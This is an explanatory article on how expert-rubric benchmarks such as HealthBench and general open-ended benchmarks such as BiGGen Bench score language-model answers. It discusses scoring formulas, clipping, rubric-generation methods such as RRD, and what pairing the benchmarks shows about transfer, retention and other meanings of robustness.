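# Pairing expert-rubric benchmarks with general open-ended benchmarks to test the robustness of AI systems

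## How does a rubric turn an open-ended answer into a score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look like school exams. But people mostly ask these models for advice, explanations and drafts, so researchers have also built benchmarks for free-text answers. Some cover one specialist field, such as medicine, and use marking criteria written by practitioners. Others cover a broad mix of requests. Developers and researchers sometimes cite good scores on both kinds as evidence that a model, or a way of training one, is robust. How well the scores support that claim depends first on how the answers are marked.

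### Why not multiple choice?

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark and the marking is hard to dispute, but the options help models find the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) showed that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions with the answer options and then without them. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models built for medicine lost the most. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a smaller average drop, from 76.9% to 57.0%, when models had to name a diagnosis without options, though on one set of skin cases accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%.

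Taking the options away makes a test harder, but each question still has a single right answer, so Nananukul and Kejriwal could have a second model check each reply against the official answer. Requests for advice have no such answer. In a typical case from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for one version of a medical benchmark, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. Two excellent replies might not share a sentence. A bad reply might get the medical facts wrong, or get them right but ignore her fear of needles.

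### Criteria, weights and judges

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. The rubric for the insulin question gives 7 points for safety monitoring instructions and 6 for addressing the fear of needles, and it takes off 8 for made-up clinical information. Each item is called a criterion, and its points are its weight.

Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall mark, like an essay grade. An analytic rubric gives separate marks for separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric, such as the insulin rubric, consists of yes-or-no items, so the grader decides only whether the answer meets each item, not how well.

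Yes-or-no grading only works if the criteria are well written. According to *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for generating rubrics, a criterion should have a clear pass condition, make sense without outside references, and test a single requirement. "Recommends aspirin and gives the right dose" breaks the last rule, because a yes-or-no grade can't give partial credit to an answer that recommends aspirin but gets the dose wrong. *Rubricon* gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Other rubrics let the writer choose from a wider range of weights.

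The grader is usually another language model, called an LLM judge. Human experts could do the grading, but they would have to repeat it for every new model. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions that one widely used medical benchmark gives its judge. The judge receives one criterion and the whole conversation, ending with the answer under test. It returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false, then repeats the process for the next criterion. This is slow, but *Autorubric* (2026) explains that a judge that sees all the criteria together tends to conflate them, and a good impression on one can influence its verdicts on the rest.

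If a criterion with negative points reads "Is overly verbose", "true" means that the answer is too long, so a good answer should get "false". The instructions explain this with examples, presumably because a judge could easily report whether the answer is good rather than whether it meets the criterion. Judges make other mistakes too, and the scoring formula uses their verdicts without correcting them.

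### The formula

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) writes out the usual rule in full. Call the points for criterion *j* of conversation *i* $w_{ij}$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The score for that one answer is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, including negative points for penalties. The denominator is the sum of only the positive points available. A perfect answer therefore scores 1, and an answer earns no points for avoiding a penalty.

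The model's overall score is the mean over all *N* conversations, which the rule then clips, meaning that it replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1:

$$S = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)\right)$$

The upper limit of 1 on the mean has no effect, because no answer can earn more than the positive points available. Each conversation counts equally, regardless of how many criteria its rubric has.

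In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight for twenty minutes and that he is sweating, and asks whether an antacid would help. A doctor writes a rubric for grading answers to his question, with four criteria that add points and one that subtracts them.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him at the start to call an emergency number | +10 | met: +10 | not met: 0 |
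| Says that this could be a heart attack | +5 | met: +5 | not met: 0 |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +3 | not met: 0 | met: +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met: +2 | met: +2 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether an antacid works | −6 | not met: 0 | met: −6 |
| Total | 20 available | 17 | −1 |
| Score | | 17 / 20 = 0.85 | −1 / 20 = −0.05 |

Answer A tells him to call an ambulance because this may be his heart, but omits advice about driving. Answer B explains acid reflux in a friendly way, suggests an antacid and half an hour's rest, and tells him to have someone else drive him to a clinic if he still feels unwell. Answer B earns 5 points for its manner and its advice about driving, but the penalty cancels them.

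### What happens below zero

Suppose the model behind Answer B scores 0.45 on a second question. Its mean over the two questions is 0.20, and clipping that mean changes nothing. If each score were clipped before averaging, Answer B would count as 0 and the mean would be 0.225. The difference is small for one mildly bad answer, but it grows when a model collects many penalties. *NPCBench* (2026), a test on nasopharyngeal cancer, raises each negative answer score to zero before averaging, while the medical rule above clips only the final mean.

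Published accounts of HealthBench disagree about how it clips scores. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) prints pseudocode that clips each answer's score, whereas Flathers and colleagues, who used the benchmark's own scoring code, report that it clips the mean. In one case from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a clinician asks for help with a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping. The model's answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, but missed 8 for not giving a specific drug dose and 10 for not telling the clinician to call for help at once. A separate criterion deducted 10 points for that same failure to call for help. On those four criteria, the total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which clipping each answer would raise to zero. Counting the failure twice seems designed to make an emergency dominate the score.

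Clipping matters most on sets of hard questions, where weak models can have a negative mean. Flathers and colleagues scored GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model from OpenAI, at 0.176 on 610 mental-health conversations. On the 119 hardest, it scored 0.000, with a confidence interval of 0.000 to 0.000. The model's penalties outweighed its gains, and clipping set both the score and the ends of the interval to zero, so these zeros don't show that the model got everything wrong or that the measurement was precise. Two models with true means of −0.01 and −0.30 would both score 0.000, and a training method that raised a model from −0.30 to −0.01 would appear to have no effect.

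A positive mean can also hide negative scores on individual answers. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, versions of the small open model Llama 3.1 scored roughly 15% to 21% overall, but a substantial share of their individual answers scored zero or less. For weak models, it is therefore useful to have the spread of scores across conversations as well as the mean.

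### HealthBench

Most of these examples come from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for them. The conversations range from a single message to several exchanges, and each ends with a user message that the model has to answer. The users include lay people and health professionals. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

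HealthBench divides its conversations into seven themes. The two largest, at a little over a fifth each, are global health, which covers whether advice suits local resources and diseases, and responding under uncertainty. Emergency referrals make up about a tenth. Each criterion also has a label for the quality it tests. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. A high HealthBench score therefore largely reflects complete and accurate content. The benchmark has no labels for medical specialty, so Flathers and colleagues had to pick out the mental-health conversations themselves.

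HealthBench has two commonly cited subsets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that leading models of the time found especially difficult. When HealthBench appeared, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on the full set and 0.32 on Hard, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 and 0.02. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which cover behaviours that physicians broadly agreed were important. Even so, physicians grading the same answer against these criteria disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A later related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adds an adjustment for answer length, which comes before the averaging according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

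Newer models score higher, but still below the top of the scale. In August 2026, the best five of the twenty models Flathers and colleagues tested scored between 0.61 and 0.63 on the mental-health conversations, too close together to rank, and around 0.4 on the hard ones.

### BiGGen Bench

*The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) presents a general benchmark, BiGGen Bench, that covers nine capabilities: following instructions, sticking to supplied material, planning, reasoning, revising a draft, safety, understanding other people's minds, using tools, and working in several languages. It has 765 prompts across 77 tasks, or about ten per task. That is few for any single task, but the tasks vary widely, from travel plans to mathematical proofs to explaining a joke.

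Each prompt has its own reference answer and rubric. The rubric contains one question about the answer and describes what would earn each score from 1 to 5. For one prompt, the question is whether the answer predicts that a character named Emma will talk Max out of breaking a castle by reminding him of something that happened to him. The judge reads the answer and gives it a single mark rather than adding up points. The overall result is the average of these marks, excluding the multilingual prompts because some of the 103 models in the original study were not tested on them.

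The lowest mark on BiGGen Bench is 1, so no score is zero or negative. An average of 4.2 is 80% of the way up its scale, but it isn't equivalent to 0.80 on HealthBench, where a score is the share of available points earned after penalties. Averaging the two scores would produce a figure with no clear meaning.

### Criteria for one question, criteria for any question

A question-specific criterion tests answers to a particular question. For example, "Tells him at the start to call an emergency number" suits the question about the man with the tight chest, but not one about hay fever. A generic criterion, such as "Is accurate", applies to any answer on any subject. MT-Bench, an older general benchmark, relies on generic criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

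A question-specific criterion already contains the expert's knowledge. The doctor who wrote it has decided that the emergency call matters most, so the judge only has to check whether the answer includes it. With a generic criterion such as "is accurate", the judge has to supply the medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this on BiGGen Bench. Judges' scores were closer to human graders' scores with question-specific rubrics than with MT-Bench's generic criteria. Oddly, domain-level criteria, which fall between the two in generality, did worse than the generic ones.

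Both benchmarks use criteria written for individual prompts. BiGGen Bench, the general benchmark, has a separate rubric for every prompt. In HealthBench, the expert benchmark, most criteria are specific to one conversation, but *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses the 34 consensus criteria, which recur across thousands of cases. The two benchmarks differ in who wrote the criteria. Practising physicians wrote HealthBench's. For BiGGen Bench, eighteen of the paper's coauthors and ten native speakers of other languages wrote the first 385 prompts and their rubrics, GPT-4 produced about as many again from those examples, and the coauthors checked one another's work.

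Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of labour, as *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) points out about BiGGen Bench, and several groups have tried to reduce this work. *Rubricon* has a language model draft five rubrics for a prompt and keeps the one that best separates strong models' answers from weak models' answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reuses the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench. It groups similar criteria, such as differently worded warnings against inventing facts, and turns each group into one reusable criterion. Two domain experts checked 500 of the group assignments and found 95% correct. Researchers can apply the resulting 29 generic criteria to a new health question without asking a physician to write a rubric for it.

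## Why test a model on both a high-stakes benchmark and a general one?

Rubrics that don't need a physician are cheap enough to use for training as well as testing. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A bad rubric does more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns from it. So a researcher with a new way of generating rubrics has to show that it produces better models, including on questions unlike those used in training.

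*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, Meta, February 2026) tries to show robustness using BiGGen Bench and HealthBench Hard, and explains the choice of both.

### Recursive rubric decomposition

If nearly every answer to a prompt meets a criterion, that criterion can't help a judge choose between them. To fix this, Shen and colleagues propose recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), which generates criteria, splits the broad ones, filters the results and sets the weights.

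A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes a list of criteria. A judge then checks each criterion against the eight answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower, more detailed criteria on the same subject.

The proposed criteria then go through two filters. One discards a criterion if it favours answers from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger one, on the assumption that such a criterion rewards the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues admit that this can fail where people would prefer caution or brevity. The other filter discards criteria that overlap with ones already on the list. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. In one test, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

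Longer lists of criteria aren't always better. In one example, a user wants the shortest possible email selling website speed improvements to online shops. The initial list has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final list has 30, including statistics, a case study, a metaphor, the steps of the process and the technical tools involved, but only a vague criterion about concise language in place of the word limit. No 100-word email could meet them all. Shen and colleagues recognise over-decomposition as a risk, and rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit it.

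The last step sets the weights. Long lists tend to contain related criteria, and with equal weights three criteria about revenue would count three times. Shen and colleagues derive their weights from a bound on the judge's error. Treat each of *m* criteria as a noisy vote on which of two answers is better. Suppose that every criterion leans towards the right answer by the same amount μ, that the noise in each has variance σ², and that the noise in any two has correlation ρ. With equal weights, the chance of a wrong verdict then satisfies

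$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that μ is half of σ. If the criteria are uncorrelated, going from 5 to 20 of them lowers the bound from 0.54 to 0.08. If ρ is 0.2, the same increase lowers it only from 0.71 to 0.59, and adding more criteria cannot lower it below 0.54.

RRD therefore reduces the influence of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. It sets the weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. It can estimate Σ from unlabelled answers, so nobody has to judge which answers are better. The argument assumes that every criterion tends to favour better answers, which the first filter makes more likely but can't guarantee.

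### Better rubrics for a judge

Shen and colleagues first tested whether RRD makes a judge more accurate. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and its labels mark which answer is correct. They had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each of the 350 pairs for which it had written both answers. They also used PPE, a set of about 10,200 pairs that people had compared on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site.

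| What GPT-4o used to judge | JudgeBench accuracy (%) | PPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Rubric from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The judge did worse with a rubric written from the prompt alone than with no rubric, and on JudgeBench it did worse than random guessing. Ties may explain part of this if they count as errors, since broad criteria often give both answers the same score.

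Most of the recovery on JudgeBench came from showing the rubric writer sample answers, which raised accuracy to 66.8%. Splitting, filtering and reweighting the criteria added another 6.5 points. The resulting 73.3% used samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google. With GPT-4o's samples alone, accuracy was 62.3%, so some of the gain probably came from knowledge that Gemini's answers added to the criteria. For a law question, for instance, one initial criterion is whether the answer considers the legal elements of malicious prosecution, while the final list names all four elements.

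With 350 pairs, the standard error is about 2.4 points. The 17.7-point gain over no rubric is far larger, but the 3.3-point gap between the two weighting schemes could be noise. Their 2.5-point gap on the much larger PPE set is less likely to be.

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) retested the equal-weight version of RRD with newer models. Its accuracy averaged 71.6% over nine sets of answer pairs, barely above the 71.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. It did better on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, but accuracy on a set of safety questions fell from 86.1% to 76.4%. These results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the kind of question, but they don't refute the full method, which uses correlation-aware weights.

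### From everyday chat to medicine

Shen and colleagues trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to find out whether better rubrics also produce better models. They sampled 4,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged eight practice answers for each prompt.

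They then tested the trained models on BiGGen Bench and HealthBench Hard, which they describe as complementary. BiGGen Bench is close to the training data, because both consist of varied requests to a general assistant. HealthBench Hard is out-of-domain and high-stakes. It tests whether the improvement carries over to clinical conversations, where physicians' standards for accuracy, safety and communication apply. The table gives scores in percent.

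| Source of the training reward | BiGGen Bench, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B | BiGGen Bench, Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Single-pass rubrics | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| RRD | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD raised both models' scores on both BiGGen Bench and HealthBench Hard. If only the BiGGen Bench scores had risen, that would have suggested that training had improved only the kind of answer the models practised.

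Training Llama with RRD added 12.2 points on HealthBench Hard, but training it with simpler, single-pass rubrics added 10.1. The medical result is therefore good evidence that training on rubrics transfers, but much weaker evidence that RRD is responsible. BiGGen Bench provides stronger evidence for RRD itself, because single-pass rubrics did not improve Llama's overall score there, while RRD added about 4 points.

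Training with single-pass rubrics also lowered Llama's score on the safety part of BiGGen Bench from 70.1 to 61.0. Small gains on the other parts almost cancelled this drop in the overall score, and its HealthBench Hard score rose by ten points in the same run. Someone who looked only at the medical score would have called the training a success. With RRD, the safety score was 70.9.

It isn't clear how far outside the training data HealthBench lies. Shen and colleagues removed toxic and duplicate prompts from their WildChat sample, but they don't describe removing medical ones, and people ask chatbots many health questions. They also report no intervals or repeat training runs for these scores, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

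Researchers give two reasons for pairing a high-stakes benchmark with a general one. The first is to test transfer, meaning whether training on general requests helps in a specialist field. The second is coverage, since each benchmark tests things the other leaves out. Researchers who train on medical data also want to check that the model hasn't lost its other abilities. All three are often called robustness, but each needs different evidence.

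### Transfer from general training

Yang and colleagues ran a similar transfer test with a method that is stricter about which criteria it keeps. It adds criteria one at a time and tests each with two comparisons. In the first, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it to violate the criterion. In the second, the model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits it to comply. The method keeps the criterion only if a judge prefers the complying answer both times.

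Suppose a question asks which of four numbers is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two steps of reasoning. Deleting the steps from a good answer leaves only the letter of the right option, so the first comparison supports the criterion. But a single sentence that rules out the other three numbers is just as good as the same argument in two steps, so the second comparison is a tie and the method rejects the criterion.

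Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on about 2,000 WildChat prompts with these rubrics. BiGGen Bench scores rose by 2 to 3 points. HealthBench Hard scores rose from 25.1 to 27.5, 29.0 to 31.8, and 35.7 to 37.7. The gains are small and are reported without confidence intervals, but all three models improved on both benchmarks.

A rise on the general benchmarks with no rise in medicine would have counted against transfer, and one of the rival methods in the same experiment produced that result. TICK, an older method that turns a prompt into a checklist, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BiGGen Bench score from 69.0 to 70.5 and its win rate on AlpacaEval, another general benchmark, from 27.8% to 33.8%. The model's HealthBench Hard score fell from 29.0 to 28.7. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the instruction-following part of the score fell by 3.8 points. A model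 that improves on general requests doesn't automatically improve in medicine, so it is worth measuring both.

The HealthBench Hard subscores also show what transferred. With Yang and colleagues' own method, the same 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points in completeness and 4.7 in communication, but only 0.5 in accuracy. The largest accuracy gain among the three models was 1.4 points. Training on everyday requests plausibly teaches a model to give fuller and clearer answers without teaching it much medicine. A claim that "medical performance improved" would be true of the average score, but most readers would take it to mean that accuracy had improved more than it did.

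Shen and colleagues found larger accuracy gains, 5.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 11.9 for Llama, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Qwen3-4B started at 55.9 on HealthBench Hard in their experiment and at 35.7 in Yang and colleagues'. Both are higher than the original score of 32 for o3, a much larger model. Yang and colleagues also clip scores before averaging rather than after, and clip each quality, such as accuracy, separately. Because scoring choices affect the results this much, a change within one experiment is more informative than the level of any score.

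### Retention after medical training

Developers of medical models have the opposite worry, that a model trained mainly on clinical questions may get worse at everything else. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,166 prompts, 90% of them medical. Three language models proposed criteria for each prompt, and only those that all three supported went into the rubric. A judge gave +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. When all eight of the model's training answers to a prompt received the same reward, a second judge compared them in pairs to break the tie.

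The model's HealthBench Hard score rose from 6.3 to 39.0, with a standard deviation of 1.04 over three evaluation passes. Zhu and colleagues trained the model only once, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much the score would vary if they repeated the training.

Three general tests measured retention. WritingBench grades open-ended writing, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. WritingBench rose from 82.6 to 88.8 and GPQA Diamond from 42.0 to 59.4, but IFEval fell from 87.3 to 74.7. The average of the three rose from 70.6 to 74.3, so the average alone doesn't show the loss. A fall on any one test counts against retention, and a fall of 12.6 points on IFEval matters to anyone who needs the model to follow instructions exactly. It happened even though 5% of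 the training prompts were included to train instruction following.

Without the tie-breaking step, the IFEval score fell much further, to 44.4, while HealthBench Hard still reached 36.4. Zhu and colleagues credit tie-breaking with preserving the model's ability to follow instructions. The effect is surprisingly large, given that tie-breaking changed the training signal for only 90 of 15,456 groups of practice answers. The gap between the two versions was already 15 points at the first of four saved checkpoints and grew to about 30, so it wasn't caused by where training stopped. But each version comes from a single training run, so some of the gap could be luck.

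After the same training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, instead improved on all three general benchmarks, with its IFEval score rising from 87.3 to 88.0. Its HealthBench Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its score on MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam, fell from 22.4 to 17.6. Because this loss was within medicine, testing general abilities wouldn't reveal it.

Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, compared several ways of training on the same HealthBench conversations. In their own method, one model acts as both teacher and student. The student answers a health question. The teacher is given the question, the student's answer and the physicians' rubric, and computes how likely each possible word is at each point in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to answer as if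 it had been given the rubric.

The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is different in each direction:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next word or word fragment *v*. In the forward version, *P* is the teacher and *Q* is the student, so the student is penalized for giving low probability to words that are likely under the teacher. The reverse version swaps them, so the student is penalized mainly for giving high probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher. The choice of version made little difference to HealthBench scores but mattered for IFEval. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on a scale from 0 to 1. Both teacher versions use fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

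| Training | HealthBench | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.169 | 0.567 | 0.716 |
| Teacher with rubric, forward | 0.215 | 0.521 | 0.716 |
| Teacher with rubric, reverse | 0.203 | 0.588 | 0.716 |
| Rubric score as reward | 0.193 | 0.580 | 0.717 |
| Imitation of reference answers | 0.136 | 0.429 | 0.720 |

The version with the best HealthBench score lost 0.046 on IFEval. The reverse version scored about 0.01 lower on HealthBench but lost nothing on IFEval. Bablani and colleagues recommend the reverse version because of results like these, though the HealthBench scores alone wouldn't support that choice. The two versions are nearly tied on HealthBench, where standard errors are at most 0.008. IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so the reverse version's apparent gain of 0.021 is roughly one standard error, too small to count as an improvement. As in the ConRub-Med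 study, each result comes from one training run.

Training a model to imitate reference answers lowered its IFEval score by 0.138 and also lowered its HealthBench score, but slightly raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A developer who had checked only MMLU would have reported no damage. A drop in score can also overstate the damage. When Bablani and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate answers it had written with the rubric in view, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.787 to 0.543. Most of that drop came from how the model formatted its answers. With a more flexible method of extracting the final number, the score was 0.785.

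Bablani and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Unlike BiGGen Bench, none of their four general tests grades free-form advice against a rubric. The tests support the claim that the recommended training preserves knowledge, arithmetic and, in most cases, the ability to follow simple instructions, but they don't show whether the model still gives good advice on a family dispute or a travel plan. ConRub-Med comes closer to testing this because it uses WritingBench, which is open-ended.

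### Covering different weaknesses

A second benchmark can be useful even without a claim about transfer or retention, because it tests something the first doesn't. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three benchmarks to test a system that searches the web and writes reports with citations: 1,000 HealthBench conversations, 776 ResearchQA questions about the scientific literature, and DeepResearchBench, which covers research tasks in many fields and grades reports for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

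The HOTE training method uses a proposer that generates research tasks, a solver that writes reports on them, and a judge that updates the rubrics as it finds new strengths and weaknesses in the reports. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver does poorly, as long as at least one of the solver's attempts succeeds, which keeps the tasks difficult but possible.

The solver can work with or without a search tool, and the benchmarks gave conflicting evidence about which was better. After training without search, the solver scored higher on HealthBench when it answered from memory than when it searched. Piao and colleagues suggest noisy search results may be the cause. On DeepResearchBench with search, the same training raised scores at first, but they declined after a certain number of steps. The researchers think the model had come to rely too much on memory. A team that tested only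 on HealthBench might reasonably have dropped the search tool and missed the decline.

Extra benchmarks are worth their cost only if they sometimes favour different versions of a model, because they would otherwise add little information. Such disagreement usually points to a weakness in the model. Piao and colleagues used only 100 HealthBench conversations for these comparisons, so the evidence is modest, but it led them to change how they trained their model. They ran 600 steps without search and then 700 steps in which half the tasks allowed it. This mixed training did better than training only with search, whether or not the model could search during the test.

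## What does "robust" mean, and what evidence does each meaning need?

Transfer, retention and coverage are reasons to run a second benchmark, but researchers also use "robust" for properties that no second benchmark measures. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a review of the machine-learning literature, found the notion "ill-defined", with subfields using different versions. Some researchers mean that an attacker can't fool an image classifier by imperceptibly changing an image's pixels. Statisticians mean that a method tolerates outliers. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a thesis, uses the word "loosely to evoke sturdiness" in new settings.

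"Robust" has at least six meanings that matter for a paired suite, a set of benchmarks with at least one expert-rubric test and one general open-ended test. Each meaning needs its own comparison.

| Meaning of "robust" | Comparison it needs | Do two benchmark scores supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a new field | The model before and after training, in a field absent from the training data | Yes, if the table includes the starting model and the field really is new |
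| Retention of old abilities | The model before and after training, on each ability that training might damage | Only for the abilities that the general benchmark tests |
| Same result under another judge | The same answers with a different judge | No |
| Reliability over repeated answers | Many answers from one model to the same prompt | No |
| Stability under rewording | Answers to the same request in different words | No |
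| Validity under optimisation | The training reward and an independent measure of quality, at several points in training | No |

A finished model's scores on the two benchmarks show only how good it is now. Adding the starting model's scores can provide evidence of transfer or retention. The meanings in the last four rows need new answers or new grades, so scoring more models in the same way isn't enough.

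Changing the judge can affect scores and rankings differently. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, two judges gave the same overall verdict on only 51.6% of answers but put the models in nearly the same order. Separately, training a model against a score can weaken the link between the score and the quality of the model's answers.

People often confuse stability under rewording with reliability over repeated answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. The score for repeated attempts is the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$. A task counts as 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and as 0 if it succeeds half the time.

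One measure of robustness to rewording is accuracy on paraphrased requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, the agent scores 0.85. An agent that gets 50% both times scores 1, so this measure is separate from ability. Because it compares two averages, it misses changes that cancel out. An agent would still score 1 if rewording made ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct.

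Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. A rising benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of reliability. To test robustness to rewording on HealthBench, researchers would have to rewrite each user's message, collect new answers and grade them against the original rubrics.

### Worst-at-k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get answers of different quality. HealthBench measures this with worst-at-k, the expected worst score among *k* answers to one prompt. Researchers generate *n* answers to each prompt, find the lowest score in every possible group of *k*, average those lowest scores, and then average over prompts. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, adapts this calculation and credits HealthBench.

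If $s_{(1)}$ is the lowest of the *n* scores, $s_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, the value for one prompt is

$$\text{worst-at-}k=\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} s_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which $s_{(i)}$ is the lowest score. Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, for a mean of 0.65. They form six pairs. The lowest score is 0.2 in three pairs, 0.7 in two and 0.8 in one, so worst-at-2 is 2.8 / 6, or about 0.47. Worst-at-4 is 0.2. A model that scored 0.65 every time would have the same mean, but its worst-at-k would be 0.65 for every *k*.

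According to DAIR.AI's summary of HealthBench, o3's worst-at-16 score is about 40%, a third lower than its average of 60%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, treats the drop as a sign that good averages hide dangerous weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that OpenAI pointed to major improvements in worst-case performance. The numbers fit both views, because 40% is higher than the 32.0% average OpenAI gives for GPT-4o, an older model, but far lower than a patient would expect from o3's average.

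The drop doesn't measure how often bad answers occur. A model that scores 0.62 on nineteen answers out of twenty and 0.23 on the other has a mean of 0.60 and a worst-at-16 of 0.40. So does a model that scores 0.80 half the time and 0.40 the other half. Their worst-at-2 scores differ, at 0.58 and 0.50, so reporting several values of *k* is useful. Some of o3's drop may also come from the judge. If the judge makes random mistakes, the lowest of sixteen grades will often be one that was unfairly low.

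*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses two alternatives for agents, the mean of the worst fifth of runs and the share of runs that reach a fixed threshold. For medical advice, the second is probably easier to interpret, since a clinic could set the threshold at the lowest quality it would accept.

### From two fields to all fields

Whether good scores on both a medical benchmark and a general one show that a model is robust is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence of construct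 validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

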